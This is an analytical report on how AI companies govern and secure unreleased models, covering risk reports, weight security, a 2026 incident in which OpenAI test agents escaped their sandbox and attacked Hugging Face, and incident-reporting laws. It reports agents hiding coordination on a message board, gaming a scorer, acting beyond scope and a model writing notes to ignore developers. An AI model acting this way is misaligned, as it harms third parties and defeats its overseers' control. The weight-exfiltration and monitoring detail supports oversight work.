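Companies rarely publish their approvals, so a risk report is usually the best evidence of how they made the decision. Maheshwari and colleagues say that a developer should write a new report whenever it deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and should use the report to argue that the model is safe to deploy. They designed their guide so that one report could meet the legal reporting duties in California, New York and the EU. The report can generally focus on the most capable or most dangerous internal model. It should give indicators of means, motive and opportunity for both the model and human insiders. They intend the insider indicators mainly for confidential submission to regulators, because a public list of who has access and how the company monitors them would help anyone who wanted to recruit or impersonate an employee.

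Anthropic's August 2026 report, at 186 pages, is a good one to try the guide on, because it covers the unreleased Model 2.

| What to look for | What the August report offers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A report when a stronger model enters internal use | Model 2 appears in a scheduled report, published 30 days after the date up to which it covers events | Timeliness unclear |
| Focus on the most capable models | The misalignment argument centres on Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Present |
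| The model's means | An argument that models probably lack strong covert capabilities | Present |
| The model's motive | Alignment assessments, known misbehaviour and evidence from training | Present |
| The model's opportunity | Monitoring, sandboxes, code review and blocking classifiers, with their limitations | Present |
| How the company approves internal use | About a page on the review before internal deployment | Present but brief |
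| When staff began using Model 2 | No public date | Missing |
| Vetting of insiders and numbers with access | Material the guide mainly reserves for regulators | Not expected in public |

Because the date is missing, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether Model 2 went unreported for five weeks or five months, or whether the review described in the report took place before heavy use began.

Anthropic builds its case on eight claims, and one of them is stronger than any single line of evidence offered for it. This claim is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely, meaning that the models probably don't have a seriously harmful aim that shows up everywhere and that the company has failed to notice. Anthropic says that experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment make such misalignment "unlikely", while experiments with deliberately bad training and a look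 at the actual training make it only "somewhat unlikely".

Combining several pieces of evidence can be legitimate. If four independent pieces each halved the odds of hidden misalignment, together they would cut the odds to a sixteenth. But if all four depended on the same assumption, for example that models behave the same way in tests as at work, together they might do little more than halve the odds. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which could weaken several lines of evidence at once.

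If that claim is wrong, the next line of defence is Anthropic's protections against a pervasively misaligned model, which it rates as only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe. It covers this point in less than a page, but spends about nine on the argument that models lack strong covert capabilities. For now, the safety case rests heavily on models being bad at hiding, and a new model could undermine it by being better at hiding.

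The report discloses embarrassing facts, including the contractor chats without biological weapons filters. Mowshowitz, who began as a sceptic of these reports, was moderately reassured, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Anthropic's rules offer some protection against omissions. The company must acknowledge each redaction and try to justify it, and at least 200 employees must receive the full text. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to it. Anthropic narrowed the rule because some material was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. That is reasonable, but it means fewer people can notice a misleading summary.

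An outside review is required if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the redactions prevent a reader from judging the conclusions. One is also required if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of Anthropic's directors, asks for it. Otherwise, outside review is voluntary.

### Signs of a weak decision

The easiest thing to check is whether a company finished its tests before staff began the work that the tests were meant to clear. If it finished them later, they had no bearing on the decision to start. Some evidence, however, is available only after staff have used the model. METR found that Anthropic's February judgement on automated research relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because most of the formal tests had become too easy for the models. Staff can answer such a survey only after working with the model. Reviewing Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus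 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, though it thought several of the supporting claims were weak. It would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A company deciding whether staff may start using a model has no such record, so the argument for Opus 4.6 would have been weaker at that point than it was in March.

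Vague triggers are another bad sign. Anthropic's policy gives no number for risks that "significantly exceed" earlier ones, and Anthropic promises to cover any model used for "large-scale, fully autonomous research" without defining "large-scale". Replacing these phrases with exact test scores would be difficult. Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified tests in 2024, partly because they could miss emerging risks and partly because its most accurate tests kept changing. A trigger based on access would be more durable, because a company can know when it first lets a model run unattended on the company's code, even though it may be unsure how capable the model is.

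Capability triggers also fail if the company misjudges the model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, after the July accident, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the model had not been monitored because the company underestimated what it could do. A rule that covered every model with access to tools, whatever its estimated ability, might have helped, but a clearer definition of "Critical" would not have helped much.

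The standard of evidence should also be clear. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes version 2's attention to misalignment during internal deployment. But it objects that some of the claims OpenAI may use to show that its safeguards work are poor, and that the framework requires only an unspecified subset of the claims. Reviewers could therefore choose the easiest claims to support.

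Finally, it matters whom the reviewers answer to. At Anthropic, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on most risk reports, and at OpenAI, leadership can overrule the Safety Advisory Group. In both companies, people who answer for the products also decide whether the risk is acceptable. That doesn't show that any decision was wrong, but it helps to know whether anyone could have objected without risking their job. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously, including to an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. It also requires the board and the trust to approve any risk report that relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous. Its August report includes a review by Claude, which may catch errors but is hardly independent.

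At OpenAI, even the existence of the reviewing team has been disputed. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had disbanded its preparedness team the month before, but OpenAI denied this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, and they would learn more from knowing who reviewed Astra and whom those people reported to.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose auditors who report directly to the board, as banks and listed companies already have. The auditors could check whether approval steps and override controls work as the company claims, and such findings stay valid for longer than tests of a particular model. But checks can lag behind releases. Anthropic commissions an outside check of its procedures about once a year, and Gomez and colleagues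 put major model releases roughly 110 days apart, so about three models could go into use between checks.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends instead that independent evaluators with access like an employee's assess the company continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. They would examine how the company monitors its internal agents, what it permits them to do and how well aligned its models are. Evaluators already inside the company could see the evidence on the day it approves a model, while there is still time to object.

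## Protecting the weights before release

A company cannot disable a stolen copy of a model's weights the way it can change a stolen password, because the copy works without any further contact with the company. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, compares the cost of training a model with the cost of running a stolen copy. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. A thief with the weights would need only the model's architecture, which the weights might reveal, and computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

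By 2024, RAND knew of one leading model, or two by a looser count, that had leaked and could not be taken back. It cited a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Some laws require thefts to be reported to a government, which may help others prepare but won't retrieve the stolen copy.

### What is different before release

RAND lists five settings in which a company may have to protect weights: training, research, internal deployment, a service offered to the public, and machines that belong to another organisation. The first three exist before release, and during the interval a company often has to protect them all at once while the model is still changing.

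Research tends to scatter copies of a model's weights. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety group FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected companies to confine them increasingly to data centres. Training also produces a series of snapshots, each a complete model, and even an early one can be worth stealing. The early version of Mythos Preview, for example, was good enough for Anthropic's staff to work with.

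Many employees also need to use the model, but few need direct access to the weights. RAND points out that most uses don't require being able to read the whole weights file. However, the exceptions include much of the research a company does on a new model.

Keeping the model secret probably helps protect it a little, since criminals are less likely to look for something they have never heard of. Secrecy is much less likely to work against an intelligence agency. It also means that people outside the company can't ask how well the model is guarded. If someone had stolen Model 2 in early August, the public would not have known that the model existed.

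An unreleased model is easier to protect in two ways. It doesn't have to answer customers over the internet, so a company can isolate it more thoroughly. Outsiders also can't copy its abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes covert distillation campaigns against its public models, often run through networks of fraudulent accounts, and estimates that new countermeasures have cut the data these campaigns collect by 90 to 99 percent. That success could make stealing the weights more tempting. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that preventing such theft becomes more important if Chinese companies can no longer distil American models.

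### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 ways of stealing weights. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the kind of attacker each should stop. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 should also have everything in SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
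|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | Access controls and logs, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, encryption in transit, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Restricted interfaces to the weights, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme |
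| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

A company that leaves weights on laptops doesn't meet even SL2. SL2 is a poor target for the interval before release, because it doesn't cover threats from insiders, and nearly everyone who uses the model then is an insider.

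RAND says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" the attacks it is meant to stop, but that a system at SL5, the top level, only "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. It required two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because it assumed that a strong attacker would get through some of them.

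The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed so widely about the higher levels that those definitions are best read as informed judgement. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others said no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND also warned that strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. For example, an excellent defence around the main copy of the weights is of little use if a second copy is badly guarded.

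*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from 2026, is a first attempt to turn the scheme's top level, SL5, into requirements for AI data centres. The think tank IFP has published a proposal for a national effort to reach SL5 in the United States. Neither document is evidence that anyone has built a data centre that meets SL5.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to the know-how behind a model. A company could protect its weights perfectly and still lose much of its lead if this know-how leaked. Weights are a file that a company can lock up in a few places, but an insight may be in source code, messages and people's heads, and a brief conversation can be enough to pass it on.

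### The main defences and what they cost

RAND describes the drawbacks of these defences but doesn't measure them. Still, its experts argued most about the defences that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture.

The simplest defence is to give fewer people access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others called such a reduction unnecessary or unworkable. Researchers who lose access must wait for someone who still has it, and these delays do the most harm when a training run fails and few people are allowed to investigate. Restricted interfaces reduce the delays by letting researchers run the model, or adjust it in approved ways, without being able to copy the weights.

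Automated accounts can have access to the weights, so they need watching too. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic has cut the number of both human and automated accounts that can reach model weights. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the company reduced "standing" access, which people hold even when they have no task that requires it. Temporary access is safer, but people have to keep requesting it.

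Requiring a second person's approval prevents one disgruntled or deceived employee from acting alone. In an early post on securing frontier models, Anthropic called this a leading security requirement and said that even AI labs without large resources could meet it. It slows work down, though, and how much depends on how often people need approval. Requiring a second signature to transfer weights to a new data centre adds almost no delay. If every experiment needed one, a researcher working at night might lose hours, and approvers who see dozens of requests a day would probably stop reading them.

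Encrypting stored weights takes few resources, and RAND expects it even at SL1, at least as a best effort. But a model has to be decrypted to run, so ordinary encryption doesn't protect it while it is in use. Confidential computing uses hardware that protects the weights during calculations too. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024. The burden is likely to fall on the engineers who design and debug the systems, because protected memory is harder to inspect.

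Isolation is the most burdensome protection. At SL5, weights that aren't serving customers are kept on a network with no connection to the outside world, and engineers can't plug in an outside device even to fix a critical fault. A company could do this with a model it was only storing, but staff want to use a new model to work on the company's code and start experiments on its servers. Each connection this research requires has to be guarded.

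Checks on insiders include vetting, monitoring and, at SL4, occasional tests of employees' integrity. RAND recommends that companies at that level also vet their investors. These measures slow hiring more than experiments, and they may drive away people who came from universities and expect an open workplace. The experts still agreed that insiders are a significant risk that deserves a lot of effort.

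The remaining defence is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Some experts thought this would be extremely useful and have almost no side effects, while others thought it would be ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

### How long a full copy would take

The size of a weights file is the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the model) multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Dividing by the permitted outgoing rate gives the time that a full copy would take:

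time = (parameters × bytes per parameter) ÷ outgoing rate

Companies rarely publish the sizes of their models, so the figures here are only illustrative. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, would take up 4 terabytes, which is consistent with RAND's statement that frontier models reach terabytes. One with 10 trillion parameters would take up 20 terabytes.

| Permitted outgoing rate | 4-terabyte model | 20-terabyte model |
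|---|---|---|
| 125 megabytes per second (a one-gigabit connection) | 8.9 hours | 1.9 days |
| 1 megabyte per second | 46 days | 231 days |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 463 days | 6.3 years |

If the only limit were the speed of an ordinary fast connection, a thief could steal a copy of the weights overnight. A company would have to keep the transfer rate below about 441 kilobytes per second for copying the smaller model to take longer than the 105 days between the first staff use of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5.

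Text would fit within that limit. For example, 1,000 agents each writing 50 tokens a second, at about 4 bytes per token, would send out 200 kilobytes per second. But moving the model to another data centre at the permitted rate would take 105 days, so the company would need an exemption for such transfers and would have to guard that exemption too. The experts may have disagreed partly because a limit would barely disrupt work if people mostly read the model's answers, but would disrupt it a great deal if they move large files.

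At 1 byte per parameter, every time in the table halves. These times apply only if the limit covers every connection from every machine with a copy. They don't apply to a copy carried out of the building on a storage device, or to distillation, in which nobody copies the file.

A bandwidth limit slows the theft of weights, but that helps only if somebody notices the copying. RAND reports that most intrusions by the most persistent attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. Anthropic said when it announced its stronger ASL-3 protections in 2025 that its systems can block suspicious traffic if they detect unusual bandwidth use. It expects eventually to set limits so low that it would be very difficult to steal the weights before being detected, even for an attacker who has otherwise significantly compromised its systems. Anthropic added that imposing the limits had forced it to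 learn how data flows out of its systems, which improved its detection of attacks.

### What companies have committed to and done

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends security in line with RAND's levels for each of its capability levels, so an outsider can at least tell which attackers the company has in mind. OpenAI's framework ties security controls to its "High" level. Anthropic has described concrete changes to its systems in more detail, but these descriptions do not commit it to keeping the changes.

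From April 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work, and it blocked most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, Fortune (2026) reported. Product teams stopped developing new features, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The reassignment is one of the few public indications of how much labour security requires.

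The company began the push at least five weeks after Mythos Preview entered wide internal use on 24 February. The ASL-3 protections were already in place by then, and there is no sign that anyone stole the model. But if models of that strength needed the extra security, the best time to add it was before staff started using the model.

### The delayed pretraining of November 2026

Anthropic made its next decision before pretraining had begun. On 30 November its chief executive, Amodei (2026), disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security around its weights and the quality of its alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

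Press accounts differ on what Anthropic delayed. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a pause in the release of the latest model, but the six weeks apply to pretraining. Amodei separately disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, and had limited staff use of one model while it continued testing.

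Delaying pretraining is the surest way to protect a model's weights, because weights that don't exist can't be stolen, but it doesn't protect models the company has already trained. Its value depends on how Anthropic uses the time. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, reports that the company is replacing outside software components with its own code to make the weights harder to steal. This resembles RAND's SL5, which restricts software to what a company writes itself or gets from an extremely reliable source. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work such as pretraining and reinforcement learning to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects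 it to make up some, but far from all, of the lost time.

Outsiders can't confirm any of this directly. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be using its computers for post-training, as it would have done anyway. Nothing visible from outside would rule that out. One reply was that an employee would expose a fake pause. A newer reason to take the statement seriously is that Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), so a false account of its training schedule could now mislead investors as well as the public.

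The end of the delay will be just as hard to judge. Amodei says Anthropic may extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", and the company will decide for itself whether it is satisfied. Deutscher reports that OpenAI has taken a similar step with its next flagship model.

### Certificates, audits and attack exercises

A security certificate means that an assessor found certain controls in certain systems on a certain date. The first thing to check is which systems it covers, because a company can hold a valid certificate for the systems that serve its customers while researchers work on the next model elsewhere. RAND's higher security levels refer to several existing government standards, including one for protecting sensitive information and one for cloud services. But RAND states that its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance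 regime, so a claim to have reached "SL3" needs even more care. Unless the company names an outside assessor, it has probably graded itself.

Attack exercises test more directly whether someone could steal the weights. The company hires people to try to steal them, or a harmless file that stands in for them. Amodei wants auditors to use simulated attacks to test how well AI companies protect their weights. A successful attack proves that there is a hole, but a failed one doesn't rule one out, because a different team, or one with a larger budget or more permissions, might have found it. RAND's SL3 therefore includes testing by an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to designs and code, as well as tests of insider threats. A company's statement that it "passed" is worth little unless it also says who the attackers were, how long they had, what access they started with and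 whether its staff noticed them. It could publish these details without revealing anything useful to a thief.

Auditors can check things that an exercise may miss, such as how many accounts can reach the weights, whether second approvals are genuine, and whether old snapshots remain on forgotten machines. They can also look for signs of a past theft, although finding none doesn't prove that no theft took place. According to Johnson, Anthropic has brought in METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators with "employee-like access" to its models. Using a model as an employee does is different from inspecting the servers that store it, and an outsider would need to know whether anyone has been asked to inspect those servers.

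Who picks the auditor also matters, because companies can currently choose a lenient one. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has proposed legal requirements for the security of weights and at least one independent evaluator per company. Its proposal includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies can't choose the most lenient.

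## The July 2026 accident with an unreleased OpenAI model

In July 2026, during an internal test at OpenAI, AI agents escaped from their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI later published a dated log of events, from which readers can work out how long the company took to notice the break-in and then to tell anyone.

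The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. As usual for such tests, OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards. According to OpenAI's technical report, the main model was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and only a few staff worked with it. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Some agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, with reduced safeguards, also took part.

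The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves came from that group. The agents soon worked out how to produce answers without solving the tasks properly. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, told Forlini that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers (*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the effort was pointless.

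### Warnings before the break-in

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note for other agents on an internal service that supplied software packages. Others found it and replied, and the service became a message board. On 26 May agents reached the internet without permission, and some used other people's exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face's site. Around that time one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access.

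On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and to the message board, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. Late on 4 July the agents' activity crashed the package service. The next day responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it, so they took it offline and rebuilt it. Tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July (UTC) agents were on the internet again.

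OpenAI's leaders treated the crash as a security fault in one piece of software. They fixed the known vulnerabilities and told the vendor. They didn't know about the message board or what it meant, although the responders on 27 June had identified it eight days earlier. OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the shorter post that they "should have". "Should have" fits the evidence better, because two groups of staff had already seen the agents communicating.

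### From the break-in to the full reports

The main activity ran from 8 to 13 July. On 9 July agents took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing platform. On 11 July they got into Hugging Face's servers, and by 13 July they had run code on 41 of them and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack publicly, on 16 July. It did not know which model was responsible, and it informed the police. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) quotes its complaint that commercial AI models had refused to help analyse the attack because their safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker. The attacking models had no such safeguards to slow them down. Hugging Face had to use an openly available model for its analysis.

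On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about agents inside its network. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face had already revoked them, which was how OpenAI learned of its role on 20 July. OpenAI publicly admitted its part on 21 July and published its full reports on 26 August, the same day METR and Redwood published theirs.

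| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: a team at OpenAI sees the message board | 19 July: the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests | About 54 days |
| 27 June: staff let the run continue | 11 July: agents enter Hugging Face's servers | 14 days |
| 11 July | 16 July: Hugging Face's public notice | 5 days |
| 11 July | 19 July: OpenAI's alert | 8 days |
| 11 July | 20 July: OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in | 9 days |
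| 20 July | 21 July: OpenAI's public admission | 1 day |
| 21 July | 26 August: full reports | 36 days |

OpenAI was slow to notice the break-in, but it admitted its role soon after finding out. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, write that OpenAI "waited" until five days after Hugging Face's notice to confirm its role, but for most of that time OpenAI did not know it was involved.

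OpenAI was also lucky to find out when it did. The alert of 19 July concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure, not the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have found out only from Hugging Face's investigators, who had found traces of OpenAI's systems in their evidence.

The alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37, more than five hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. If OpenAI's later rule about pausing within 30 minutes had applied to that alert, the tests would have stopped more than two hours before the agents read those secrets.

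The Record noted that OpenAI's first admission did not say what data the agents accessed, or how long they had access before anyone detected them. OpenAI (2026) called the main model "pre-release" in its notice of 21 July, then explained a week later that it was a research prototype the company had never planned to release. The correction matters because a company normally tests a model most heavily when preparing to release it, and OpenAI had no such plans for this one. The public learned of the model only four days before OpenAI stopped all use of it on 25 July.

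Also on 28 July, Modal's technology chief confirmed that an OpenAI agent had hacked one of its customers, as Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports. OpenAI's update that day mentioned four accounts on four outside services but did not name the services. Hugging Face, the victim, published a detailed technical timeline the same day, according to Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. Its full account came out 29 days before OpenAI's.

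### OpenAI's changes and omissions

OpenAI removed the package service from the research environment where the agents had misused it. It now runs high-risk code in stronger sandboxes behind two independent layers of network controls. It locked away the research model's weights, but didn't find and shut down the last related version until 29 July. It also paused some training, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the end of August. OpenAI is also writing rules on when staff must escalate a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

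Before the accident, OpenAI had automated monitors that read models' reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these tests. OpenAI says its present monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors during the investigation by studying this kind of behaviour, so they should do well on this case. A warning also reached staff on 27 June, so clear rules about stopping a run may help more than better monitors.

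OpenAI also found that using the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI can't leave every production safeguard on, because some would hide the abilities the test is meant to measure. But reading a model's reasoning doesn't lower its score, so OpenAI could have monitored these tests without spoiling the results.

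Forlini found that OpenAI's technical report omitted the prompt researchers had given the agents, the code that Hugging Face had included in its own account, and the agents' messages, some of which OpenAI staff had shown three weeks earlier at Black Hat, a security conference. The shorter post partly makes up for this by quoting messages and reasoning. One agent wrote that attacking a third party with a leaked credential was "potentially outside intended scope", then reasoned its way into continuing.

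The number of agents was also missing. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood counted about 700 that attacked Hugging Face and 1,200 that used the message board, and that OpenAI confirmed the first figure. Their review covered only 7 to 13 July, so it did not verify OpenAI's account of the May and June warnings. OpenAI's report does not explain the decision on 27 June to let the run continue. State officials may still ask for an explanation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the Alabama attorney general has subpoenaed the company.

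### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic began the review prompted by OpenAI's admission on 23 July. By the next day it had found its three incidents among the 141,006 test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It had missed the earliest, from April, for about three months. Anthropic notified the outside testing firm and the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. Neither of the two victims it had reached by then had noticed anything.

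One of the three incidents involved an internal research model, which scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before concluding that the target was real and stopping. Anthropic had wrongly told its models that they had no internet access, and it considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This is a fair distinction from the OpenAI case, in which agents had to defeat the controls to get out, but the distinction is weaker for Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised that it was attacking a real system and carried on.

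Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that the testing firm was Irregular and that models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations during tests with the firm. Meta's model was still in development, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. A company that tests its models through a contractor depends on the contractor's network settings as well as its own.

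OpenAI handled a breach in Australia much less well than the July accident. During an internal test on 18 June, an agent broke into a government portal for health statistics, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). OpenAI discovered this in mid-August and told the agency about four weeks later, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September. OpenAI said it had wanted to give a full account first, and apologised for not sharing preliminary findings sooner. In July, it had disclosed its involvement within a day of learning of it, but by then Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was looking for the culprit.

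The table lists these cases alongside others from 2026. The model in the two Australian cases may have been one that OpenAI had already released.

| Incident | When it happened | First public word |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders reach Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor | April | Outside reports, April |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, 16 July |
| OpenAI agents break into a Modal customer's application | 9 July | Modal, 28 July |
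| Claude models break into three organisations | From April | Anthropic, 30 July |
| A Meta model in development breaks into an outside system | No date given | Meta, early August |
| Claude Mythos 5 takes unauthorised actions in a British government test | No date given | UK AI Security Institute, by 10 August |
| Six cases of misbehaviour at OpenAI, one with an unreleased model related to Astra | From October 2025 | OpenAI, 16 September |
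| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian health statistics portal | 18 June | Australia's prime minister, 23 September |
| An OpenAI model obtains unpublished fire statistics in New South Wales | Probably June | OpenAI, 2 October |

Four of the nine cases became known through the company that built the model, and five through someone else. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) covers the first case, and *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (ABC News, 2026) covers the last. Counting incidents individually would raise the share that became known through the companies, because Anthropic's row contains three incidents and OpenAI's September row contains six. Either count omits incidents that neither the company nor the victim has noticed.

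The six cases that OpenAI disclosed in September were mostly less dramatic than the break-ins. In the case involving the unreleased model, OpenAI found 27 summaries of the model's own work in which it had written instructions to ignore developers' messages. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI now promises to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving third parties will take longer, with no stated limit. The break-ins at Hugging Face and in Australia would probably both have been in that group, so the promise gives the least assurance to the people who most urgently need to know.

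Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Many of these cases were not yet public. OpenAI was again pausing training on its most capable models.

The total includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most cases are not known to have caused harm. Mills's sources also say companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where the task was otherwise impossible. At that rate, about 667,000 runs would produce 10,000 attempts. Outsiders would need to know how many cases reached somebody else's systems to judge how serious the problem is.

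## What developers must tell governments about unreleased models

OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in a day after discovering it, but it may not have had to tell any government. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the European Union's AI Act set out what developers must report about models the public can't use. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which defines a reportable incident exactly as California and New York do, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). The EU law is accompanied by a Code of Practice, a voluntary document that describes one accepted way to comply.

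### The rules in December 2026

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated rewrite on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The rewrite, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026) still listed that date in late October. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them until 2 August 2026.

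| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force? | Yes | No, starts 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties also require yearly revenue above $500 million | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations |
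| Does internal use count? | Yes, for frameworks, risk summaries and incidents | Yes, for the same three | Often, but the boundary is unsettled |
| Regular filings | Summary of internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | The same, but the state must agree to another schedule; registration every two years | A safety framework; a detailed report on each model that reaches the market |
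| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or the same 24 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| What is public | The framework and a report on each deployed model | The same, plus a list of registered developers | Summaries, where they help to assess or reduce risk |
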